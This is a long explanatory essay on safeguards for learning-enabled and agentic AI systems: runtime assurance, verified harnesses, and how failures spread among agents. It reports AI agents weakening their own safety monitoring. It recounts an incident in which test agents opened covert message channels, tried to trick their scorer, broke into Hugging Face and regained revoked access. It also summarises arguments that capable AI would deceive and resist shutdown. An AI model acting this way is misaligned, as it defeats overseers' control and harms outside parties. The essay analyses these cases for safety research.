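In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) describes how engineers at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, tested conventional safeguards around a neural network on a taxiing aircraft. The network used camera images to estimate where the centre line of the taxiway or runway was, so that the aircraft could steer along it. Conventional monitors made their own estimates from GPS, inertial sensors and a simpler vision program. A supervising program used the aircraft's position and predicted stopping point to choose between continuing at normal speed, slowing down and halting. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, so the aircraft made fewer needless stops on the runway.

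To provoke failures, the engineers trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the monitors can catch a badly trained network, but not how often they would.

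Collins later tested a neural network that planned how to avoid other aircraft, with a conventional program that could choose a backup plan instead. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) also reports a mathematical analysis of a collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres. But the analysis found a case in which it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a case, which is a good reason to have a backup.

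The most detailed flight results come from a modified F-16 with a human pilot. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a system called Guardrails 14 times over five flights, while the pilot tried to break its limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet when the pilot tried to climb or dive out of that band. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the force on the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the controls lag slightly. Designers who can't accept that excess have to set the limit lower.

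Guardrails doesn't switch abruptly to its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It continuously computes $h$, the smallest safety margin that would remain if the backup took over now, and blends the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

The designer chooses $\beta$, which sets how early the system begins to intervene. With $\beta = 0.1$ per metre, a request for full acceleration 100 metres from the lorry would make the car accelerate at 2.9 m/s² instead of 3. At 60 metres, where the margin is only 3.4 metres, the same request would make the car brake at 2.7 m/s².

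All 14 tests succeeded, but even if they were independent trials, that result would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 19%. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the mathematical proof, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. The proof covers any command, so in that respect the human pilot is a fair substitute for a neural network, but a network might produce rapid, erratic commands that no pilot would.

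In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues used drones to rehearse the inspection of a spacecraft. A neural network controlled the drones, and runtime assurance enforced limits on their position and speed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes two further safeguards behind the runtime assurance for flight tests of a neural network autopilot: a second automatic safety trip and a human pilot ready to take control.

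Cofer asks whether engineers can always make the monitor and the backup simpler to verify than the learned component. The backup may not need to be simpler. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network. In their case study, groups of F-16s provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The monitor is harder to simplify. A program can easily check whether an aircraft is below 18,700 feet, but checking whether the shape under a car is a person requires the kind of perception that engineers use learned models for.

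### Containment verification

A software agent has no momentum and acts only through requests that its harness carries out. The harness can therefore block a forbidden request without having to predict several seconds ahead. Moon and Varshney's containment verification is a method for proving that the harness will always block such requests.

The harness accepts only certain kinds of action, such as "read this file" or "call this tool", each with set fields to fill in. For the proof, Moon and Varshney replace the model with an empty procedure that may return any of these actions, with any values, in any order. The prover must then show that the harness behaves properly in every case. These cases include anything a highly capable and hostile model might request, so the result doesn't depend on the model's training or motives.

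Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of actions that the harness accepts. At step $i$ the harness is in state $s_i$, the model requests action $a_i$, the harness produces an outside effect $e_i$ (possibly nothing), and its state becomes $s_{i+1}$. The safety rule $\Pi$ is a condition on these four things. The theorem's conclusion is

$$\text{for every sequence } a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots \text{ in } \mathcal{A} \text{ and every } i \ge 0:\quad \Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \text{ holds}$$

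In words, no series of requests can make the harness break the rule. The theorem has two premises:

1. A simplified model of the harness obeys the rule for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The detailed model of the harness starts in a state that matches the simplified one, and each step it can take matches a step of the simplified model for the same action. If the simplified step obeys the rule, so does the detailed one.

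The two models match at the start, and if they match before a step, they match after it. By induction, every step of the detailed model has a counterpart in the other model that obeys the rule.

Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. They proved that PocketFlow reads files only inside a given folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps, and they compiled the verified program into Python. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents, and Dafny checked each part in at most 2.5 seconds. PocketFlow accepts only four kinds of action, and nobody yet knows how well the method works for a framework that accepts dozens.

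The guarantee for the running system also depends on everything the agent does to the outside world passing through the checked interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the invoice agent also has a web browser logged in to the bank, it can send any sum through the browser, even though the theorem about its harness remains true. Such side routes are easy to overlook, as when supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

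### A payment limit for the invoice agent

Suppose the company wants no payment above 5,000 dollars and no more than 550,000 dollars going out in any clock hour, slightly above the usual 500,000. The harness keeps a running total $s$, which starts each hour at zero. The rule $\Pi$ is that if the harness sends $x$ dollars, then

$$x \le 5{,}000, \qquad s + x \le 550{,}000, \qquad s' = s + x$$

where $s'$ is the new total. If the harness refuses a payment, the total stays the same. The total starts below the limit and no step can take it above, so it stays below for every sequence of requests. The running total matters because an agent could otherwise get around the first limit by splitting 50,000 dollars into a hundred payments of 500.

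The proof by itself doesn't cover all 20 copies working at once, because Moon and Varshney leave concurrency out of their model. If the total is 549,500 dollars and two copies each request 500 at once, the harness might approve both before updating the total. If all 20 copies each request 5,000 at once, the overshoot could reach 95,000 dollars. The company can prevent this by putting all requests in a single queue, which would hardly slow anything down with only one payment every 3.6 seconds.

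The limits leave a lot of room for harm:

| Rule | What it prevents | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| At most $5,000 per payment | A single huge payment | Many smaller ones |
| At most $550,000 an hour | A larger loss in one hour | All $550,000 going to a forger |
| Only accounts on a list that the agent can't edit | Payment to an unknown account | Payment to the wrong supplier on the list |
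| At most $10,000 a day to one account without a clerk's approval | One account collecting more than that | A forger who controls fifty accounts |

The last rule should apply its limit to each account number, not each supplier name. If a forger put one account number against a hundred suppliers' names, a limit per supplier would let through up to $1 million a day, instead of the $10,000 allowed by a limit per account.

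None of these rules would stop a typical mistake. The agent's usual wrong payments are well under every limit, and it may also confuse two suppliers with similar names that are both on the list. The company would still lose about $2,000 an hour. The limits reduce the worst-case loss, but the company still needs the check, the clerks and the audits for ordinary errors.

### Rules that don't fit on an action

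Moon and Varshney accept that their method can't enforce honesty, because whether a message is deceptive depends on its meaning. A rule such as "Pay only genuine invoices" is hard to enforce for a similar reason. The harness receives only an amount and an account number, and neither shows whether the supplier delivered the goods.

Companies can often replace a rule that a program can't check, such as one against paying forged invoices, with a stricter one that it can. The software around a payment agent could require a matching purchase order and delivery record, both from systems that the agent can't change. This would catch most forged invoices, but it would also send legitimate invoices that lack these records to a clerk. The approach works for payments because businesses already keep such records, whereas no equivalent record shows whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound.

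Some rules need a second model to apply them. For example, enforcing "Never email personal data outside the company" requires judging whether a text contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) treats compliance with such rules as a matter of probability and computes an upper bound on the risk. The bound holds even if the components' failures are correlated. Suppose an email leaks data only if a classifier and a redaction tool both miss it, and each misses 1% of cases. If their misses are independent, 1 case in 10,000 leaks, but if they miss the same texts, 1 in 100 does. Since AI models tend to share errors, 1 in 100 is the safer figure to plan with.

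*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most current safeguards for agents apply rules to one request or prompt at a time, so they can miss the harmful sequences that SafetyDrift tries to predict. It examines monitors that check the whole record of an agent's actions against a rule about their order. The running total in the payment example is a simple case. The harness can enforce any rule that depends only on what it has already seen and done, but someone has to think of the dangerous sequence before they can write a rule against it.

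Blocking an unsafe step also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights one in which a safeguard intercepted most unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions, but the agents did not reliably complete their tasks safely. An agent can leave a customer with no order without breaking any rule, if it cancels the old order and then can't place the new one. A harness that refuses actions therefore also needs the transactions and safe stopping points that Nowaczyk recommends.

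### Giving the agent as little access as possible

The fewer things an agent can do, the more a proof about its harness guarantees. Moon and Varshney warn that if the harness lets the agent run any program through a general command line, the proof guarantees little more than that the agent used the command line. Limiting what the agent can do is a version of least privilege, an old security principle under which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and propose payments, but it doesn't need to edit the supplier list, log in to the bank or install software.

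Least privilege is harder to maintain when agents can ask other agents for help. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes the danger that an agent without access to a sensitive tool gives an innocent-sounding task to another agent that has it. For example, the invoice agent, which can't edit a supplier's account number, might get it changed by asking a records agent to "bring the supplier's details up to date". *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes that an agent acting on another's behalf should never have more authority than the agent that asked. Under that rule, the records agent would have to refuse the invoice agent's request, even though it may edit supplier details when a clerk asks.

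Narrow access makes an agent less useful. A programming assistant, for example, needs to run programs, so for such agents the proof covers less and the company has to rely more on isolating the computer they run on. The case for containment is therefore much stronger for agents that pay invoices than for general-purpose agents.

### Safeguards that fail open

A safeguard is itself a program that can crash, and the effect of a crash depends on how the company connects the safeguard to the harness. If the check sends a veto only when it finds something wrong, a crash stops the vetoes and the harness makes every payment. If the harness instead waits for the check to approve each payment, a crash stops the payments, just as a loss of air pressure applies the Westinghouse brake on a train. Each approval should also name the amount and the account and expire quickly, so that neither the agent nor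 a forger can reuse an old one.

For the invoice agent, failing closed is also cheap. If the check is down for an hour, the company pays about 970 valid invoices late, which costs less than the 160 dollars estimated earlier for a full day's delay. If the check fails open, 6 more wrong payments go out, costing about 3,000 dollars, and an attacker who caused the crash could take far more. The check must also come before the payment because, as Sharma and Shah note, the side effects may already have happened by the time a filter examines an agent's final output.

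A safeguard can also fail open while appearing to work. Moon and Varshney found this in their own method. One of their example agents read documents from an approved list, but the standard template for the safety rule had a field only for tool calls. In one mode of the experiment, the AI model that wrote the specification left that field empty. The resulting rule, that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list, was true because the record contained no tool calls. The proof and three tests designed to catch bad specifications all passed, although nothing checked which documents the agent read.

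Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to at least one situation that can occur. The company can run a similar test by regularly sending the harness a payment it must refuse. If the payment goes through, the safeguard is broken, even if the proof looks good. The test should use an account the company owns.

### Flaws underneath and attacks on the safety layer

The harness runs on an operating system, which runs on a chip, and the proof applies only if both work correctly. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system that had existed for nearly a decade before it came to light in April 2026. It let a program with ordinary permissions take full control of the computer, and such a program could then bypass any harness.

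Moon and Varshney reply that a proof about conventional code doesn't become weaker as models become more capable, whereas methods that rely on a model's good behaviour may. They are right about the proof, but more capable models are better at finding ways around it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed software containing 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered 1, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may have remembered some of the bugs from their training, but the count also rose, from 0 to 1 to 5, on the nine bugs that no model recognised. Anthropic's researchers also found new flaws in macOS, part of Linux, the Rust compiler and a component that checks a chip's firmware.

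Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and they can place the harness on a separate computer. The danger from the remaining flaws also depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can run its own programs has far more ways to attack the operating system than one that can only fill in an amount and an account number.

Even a proof checker can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) recounts how Lean, a proof checker widely used by mathematicians and programmers, accepted a false proof in July 2026 that someone had produced with AI assistance. A slightly outdated version of a second, independently written checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. A proof is very unlikely to fit two unrelated bugs by accident. Ramana Kumar, who published the proof, believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI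 had seen a public report of one of the bugs. Two independent safeguards protect much better against accidents than against someone who is looking for a way through both. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report for Lean.

Attackers may also target the safety layer directly. Triton, the malware used against a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was discovered only because the emergency shutdown controllers failed into their safe state. If the attackers had reprogrammed the controllers successfully, the plant could have run normally for months without its last line of protection, possibly without anyone knowing until an emergency. The usual reliability figures for shutdown equipment don't account for tampering, because they describe how often parts wear out.

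An AI agent may damage its safeguards without any outside attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the safety monitoring around them. The agent therefore must not be able to change the harness, its settings or the lists it reads. This is easy for the invoice agent, but harder if the company also uses AI agents to maintain its software, because the harness is software too. One remedy is to require a person to approve any change to the harness. Another is a physical switch that has to be turned before the safety computer accepts a new program.

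### What a proof costs

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be practical for most software, such as a program that pays invoices. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

AI has made it practical to formally verify much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A conventional program checks the proofs, so no person has to read them.

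The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that these programs finish without crashing or misusing memory on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled computing environment. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, adds that the proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time. They don't guarantee that a harness never sends a forbidden payment, but they help remove flaws from the software that a harness relies on. If Claude can produce proofs on this scale, a proof for a harness with one kind of action and four rules should be feasible.

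Stating the right rule is now the harder task. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Programs can translate rules from ordinary language into formal ones, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* concludes that the results, though usually well formed, often don't mean what the original did. For example, if a company wants a limit of 5,000 dollars per invoice but the formal rule sets that limit per payment, the proof will succeed, and the agent could still pay a 50,000-dollar invoice in ten instalments.

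## Finding out whether a failure dies out or spreads

The harness limits how much one wrong payment can cost, but the company's total loss also depends on whether one failure causes others. Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem since the first reactors. Some of their designs damp an accidental power surge, while one notorious design made such surges worse.

### Reactors that slow themselves down, and Chernobyl

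When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split further atoms. The reproduction number, R, of this chain reaction is the average number of further splits each split causes. A reactor at steady power has an R of exactly 1. If something pushes R slightly higher, the power rises, and safety depends on how the extra heat affects R.

In most power reactors, water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. Hotter water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, while hotter fuel absorbs more of them without splitting. Both effects lower R, so the surge dies away. Engineers in Idaho demonstrated a similar effect on 3 April 1986 with EBR-II, a small experimental reactor. They disabled its automatic shutdown and switched off the coolant pumps at full power. The reactor heated up and its parts expanded, which let more neutrons escape, and the chain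 reaction almost stopped within minutes.

Three weeks later, the feedback at Chernobyl had the opposite effect. Graphite slowed the reactor's neutrons, and the cooling water mainly absorbed them. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. During a test at low power, with most of the control rods pulled out, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. As the rods went in, the graphite sections at their lower ends pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing sections arrived. The shutdown therefore added power for the first few seconds, and the surge destroyed the reactor.

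How fast a failure spreads matters, as well as whether it spreads. A nuclear chain reaction can go through about 10,000 rounds a second. If all the neutrons appeared at once, an R of only 1.001 would multiply the power about 22,000 times in one second. Reactors are controllable because just under 1% of the neutrons appear seconds later. As long as the reaction needs those late neutrons to keep going, it grows slowly enough for people and machinery to respond.

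Self-limiting reactions can still cause harm after they stop. At Fukushima in 2011, the chain reactions stopped when the earthquake struck, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel, which melted after the tsunami knocked out the cooling.

### The arithmetic of spread

If each failure causes R others on average, one failure leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. When R is below 1, the total is

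$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

This gives 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95, so when R is near 1, a small change in R greatly changes the total. At R = 1.2 the sum grows without limit, reaching about 32 after ten rounds and 225 after twenty.

These are averages, and any single chain can differ by chance. If the further failures occur at random and independently, about 69% of chains die out even at R = 1.2, most of them early. A company that has seen two failures die out can't conclude that R is below 1, because at R = 1.2 both would die out nearly half the time.

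*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats R for AI agents as the product of two factors. The first is the number of other agents that an affected agent reaches before somebody corrects or isolates it. The second is the chance that each of those agents adopts the unsafe behaviour and passes it on.

The same reasoning works for the invoice agent. Suppose the company lets the agents edit the supplier list, and one copy enters a wrong account number. Other copies consult that record 10 times a day when they update related ones, such as those of the supplier's subsidiaries, and they repeat the mistake 4% of the time. If nobody corrects a wrong record for three days, R is 10 × 0.04 × 3 = 1.2, and one wrong record becomes about 32 in roughly two weeks. If each supplier receives one $500 payment a day, the company pays about $48,000 into the wrong accounts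 because of those 32 records. If a clerk corrects every wrong record after one day, R falls to 0.4, and one mistake leads to an average of 1.7 wrong records and a loss of about $830.

The clerk reduces both the number of payments each bad record misdirects and the time it has to corrupt other records. But the simplest remedy is to stop the agents from editing the list, which brings R to zero for this route.

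### Three ways for AI failures to multiply

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba et al., 2026) points out that many failures of a language model end at its output unless a person or another program acts on it. Agents constantly act on a model's output, and their failures can multiply in three ways.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent the same faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software look for a twenty-first input value when it had only 20, and the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines. Many couldn't start normally to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

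In the CrowdStrike failure, no computer passed the fault to another, so R was zero, but 8.5 million machines still crashed. If a fault hits $N$ machines at the outset, the expected total is $N/(1-R)$, which equals $N$ when R is zero. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage by making $N$ smaller. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those machines and waited, the update would have crashed about 85,000.

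A new version of an AI model can reach all its copies just as quickly. If an update makes the invoice agent misread European decimal commas, all 20 copies start making the same mistake in the same hour. The company can limit this by running the new version on one copy for a day, which exposes 1,200 payments instead of 24,000. This works less well against faults that appear only in rare conditions, such as the end of the tax year, because every copy may have the update by then.

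**Contagion.** An agent's mistake can also enter another agent's input through a message, a shared file or a stored memory. If the mistake is stored in memory, an agent misled on Monday can act on the false information on Friday. Pan and colleagues cite experiments on a related risk, in which some hierarchies of agents broke their authorisation rules more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even though they completed more of their tasks.

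**Setting off other systems.** An agent's action can trigger programs that have nothing to do with AI. For example, a series of wrong payments might empty a company's account, so that the bank rejects the payroll. Automated systems have set each other off in financial markets for years. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. According to the US market regulators' report, an automatic safeguard at a futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then steadied and began to recover.

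Engineers call such safeguards circuit breakers, and Pan and colleagues recommend them for networks of agents. A short pause works when the spread depends on rapid reactions. It helps much less with a wrong account number in a shared file, because the number will still be there when the agents resume.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured R directly. They connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 in three ways and gave them 36 fictional questions with two possible answers. Each time, they planted a false answer in one copy and counted how many of that copy's neighbours accepted it. For 12 of the questions, they let the process run until it ended.

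| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that accepted the false answer (R) | Share of the other agents reached in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

An exposed neighbour accepted the false answer a third of the time in all three arrangements, so R rose only because each agent had more neighbours. This acceptance rate came from the experiment's design. Each agent had its own source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, while reports from other agents had a stated reliability of 80%. In all 420 decisions, the model trusted whichever was higher and declined to answer if they were equal. Two of the six sources were below 80%, so on average a third of the agents would trust another agent's report over their own source. The experiment shows how extra links raise R when the acceptance rate is fixed, but not how often the model accepts false answers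 in ordinary work.

It also shows why an R above 1 doesn't always produce a large outbreak. In the fully connected group, the first round reached every agent that would ever accept the false answer, and the spread ended there.

Cutting links lowers R, but it also deprives agents of information that could correct them. Niu and colleagues calculated this trade-off for 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, independently of one another. To be right 90% of the time by majority vote, an agent needs to hear from 16 others. With their middle setting for how readily agents accept errors, R is 0.64 at 16 links per agent and 1.2 at 30. In computer simulations without language models, the error reached at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs at 16 links and 19.6% at 30. If agents accept errors twice as readily, R is already 1.28 at 16 links, so no network can both reach 90% accuracy and keep R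 below 1. Language models' errors tend to be correlated, which makes the trade-off worse because the vote then needs more agents.

R rises with the number of links only if every link carries the same amount of influence. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its neighbours, extra links leave R unchanged.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found much wider spread. They planted errors in groups of agents that worked together over several rounds and reused each other's text. Their model has two rates: $\beta$, the chance per round that an agent adopts a false claim from a neighbour that holds it, and $\delta$, the chance per round that an agent drops the claim. A newly introduced error tends to grow if

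$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\rho(A)$ measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent hears from the same number of others, $\rho(A)$ is that number.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four layouts. $\beta$ ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, but $\delta$ was never above 0.025, so agents rarely dropped a false claim after adopting it. By the end, between 82% and 100% of the agents held the false claim. Even with the lowest $\beta$, the highest $\delta$ and only one neighbour per agent, the left side of the inequality is about 15 times the right. Making agents sceptical enough of each other to get below the threshold would defeat the purpose of having them work together. Helping them find and drop false claims looks more promising.

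The results probably differ from those of the grok-4.3 experiment because the agents had different evidence available. Niu and colleagues gave each agent its own source and told it how far to trust the others. In Xie and colleagues' work, a false claim could look better supported each time another agent repeated it. They then added a program that tracks where each claim came from and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. It kept the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs, without changing which agents could communicate.

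Like false claims, unsafe behaviour can spread. Wu and colleagues tested four models on 20 simulated workplace tasks under three conditions. The models did a legitimate task, received a direct request for a harmful action, or took over unfinished work in which another agent was already heading towards that action.

| Model | Harm in legitimate tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after taking over unsafe work |
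|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that almost never starts something harmful may therefore continue it readily. Companies that test their agents one at a time would miss this, because such tests measure how often failures start but not how far they spread. At 40% adoption, R passes 1 when an affected agent reaches more than 2.5 others before somebody isolates it. At 95%, reaching two others is enough. Both thresholds assume that an agent that continues the harmful work also passes it on. Wu and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they observed no chain of infections. They also ran each task only once per condition, and finding no harm in 20 legitimate tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

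### Measuring spread before an accident

A company may be able to estimate the risk of a full outbreak without setting one off. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual agents responded to errors in their input and used the results to predict how errors would spread through a whole group. In tests with three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed spread, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A conventional statistical prediction that left out the individual agents had a correlation of 0.47. The method can help a company choose the safer of two designs, but a good ranking doesn't establish that R is below 1 in either.

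The company also has to find out which agents can reach each other. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing AI agents and found a setup in which two supposedly separate runs could exchange information over a shared default network. Another setup gave each run its own network and blocked the exchange. They recommend placing a new, harmless marker in one run and checking whether it turns up in another.

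The firm with the invoice agent could extend this test to its records by planting 30 harmless, recognisable errors in the records of fictitious suppliers and counting the copies that the agents make directly from them. If it finds 12, R is about 0.4 and probably below 0.65. If it finds none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1. Both limits assume that the copies occur independently. They would be unreliable if one planted error produced all 12 copies, because another might produce a hundred.

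### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a failure spread among real agents on a large scale. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without open internet access. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Many agents with apparently impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat instead.

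There had been warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes in a shared software store since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an improvised message board there, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store and put it out of service. OpenAI closed the known gaps over the next two days and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, agents found another way to leave messages.

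METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the work with a researcher from Redwood Research. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. Eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent much of their effort trying to trick the program they thought would score them.

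Some agents hoped that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had clues about the scoring. On 11 July, after one of them found a way into the company's systems, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part in total. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes the reasoning of one agent that considered the activity malicious and stayed out.

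At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. As Perez notes, the company stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI investigated after an alert that day, and on 20 July it stopped the test and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. A failure can therefore keep spreading after an agent's run ends if its files remain where other agents can read them.

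Nobody can calculate R from these figures. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so some of the growth on the board came from those new agents. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Many agents may therefore have started cheating for the same reason, without learning it from each other. The rapid rise on 11 July is better evidence of contagion, because it followed a post about a specific discovery.

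The incident also doesn't show that such an outbreak would have died out by itself, because outside intervention cut it short. It doesn't show how often ordinary products would behave this way either. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the program and instructions from its commercial coding product could make a model's attempts to break into other systems over 100 times rarer. METR's account is also limited because its investigators relied on AI agents to analyse most of the records, and events after 13 July were outside their remit.

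### Whether ordinary safeguards can bound AI failures

Safety researchers had a version of this dispute long before modern AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the two sides. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other quickly. His critics pointed to organisations that run dangerous technology for long periods without a major accident, through training, backup equipment and a culture of reporting problems. One attempt to reconcile them holds that an inevitable accident hardly matters if the system will be retired before it happens. But organisations with good records tend to relax their procedures, which makes the accident likely to happen sooner. Perrow's critics might call the decision not to stop OpenAI's test on 27 June a preventable lapse,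 while Perrow might have said that such lapses are to be expected.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect familiar safeguards to keep AI failures within bounds. Their best argument is that harm requires power as well as ability. Businesses and governments decide what an AI system may control, and usually want to see it work reliably in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. Audits, monitoring, restricted access, fail-safes and circuit breakers can also help prevent a disaster, and none of these depends on the AI having good intentions. When they fail, a resilient society limits the damage and learns from it. Each safeguard lowers the reproduction number by reducing how many systems a failure reaches or how long it has to spread.

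Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach the opposite conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training produces AI systems with goals that nobody chose. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computers and influence, and harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a sufficiently capable AI would try to gain resources and avoid being stopped. Each success would make the next one easier. Unlike a faulty brake, such an AI would try to get around the people repairing it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Chernobyl, among other cases, because a self-reinforcing process can move faster than its operators can respond. They add that engineers normally learn from accidents, but nobody would get a second attempt after losing control of an AI more capable than humanity.

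Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a good record in minor roles proves little, since a capable AI with bad goals would have good reason to behave well until it could win. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of deception speculative. They also doubt that greater intelligence leads so easily to power, because acting in the world takes time, resources and other people's cooperation, and defenders can use AI too.

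The July incident weakens the claim that people decide how much power an AI has. The agents obtained access to the internet and to Hugging Face that nobody had given them, and OpenAI's alerts led it to stop them only nine days after the attack took off. But OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test, and Hugging Face locked the agents out by ordinary means. The agents' main aim was to understand how a test scored them, which is far from seeking control of the world. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators and published by Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless argues that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

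For systems like the invoice agent, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case, because the company can measure how errors spread and remove the routes they take. Their case is weaker for agents that can write programs and look for new routes, because an R measured last month may no longer hold once the agents find another way to communicate.

Researchers could help settle the dispute by running the same test of spread on each new generation of models, first with the safeguards unchanged and then with improved ones. If better safeguards kept R below 1 as the models became more capable, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor, whereas if R kept climbing past 1 despite the improvements, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. How long staff take to notice a failure, relative to how long the failure takes to double, also matters.

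A rising R would seriously weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but a low R would do little to reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a dangerous AI to look safe while it is still weak. To address their concern, researchers would need tests that models can't distinguish from real use, or reliable ways to read a model's aims from its internal workings.

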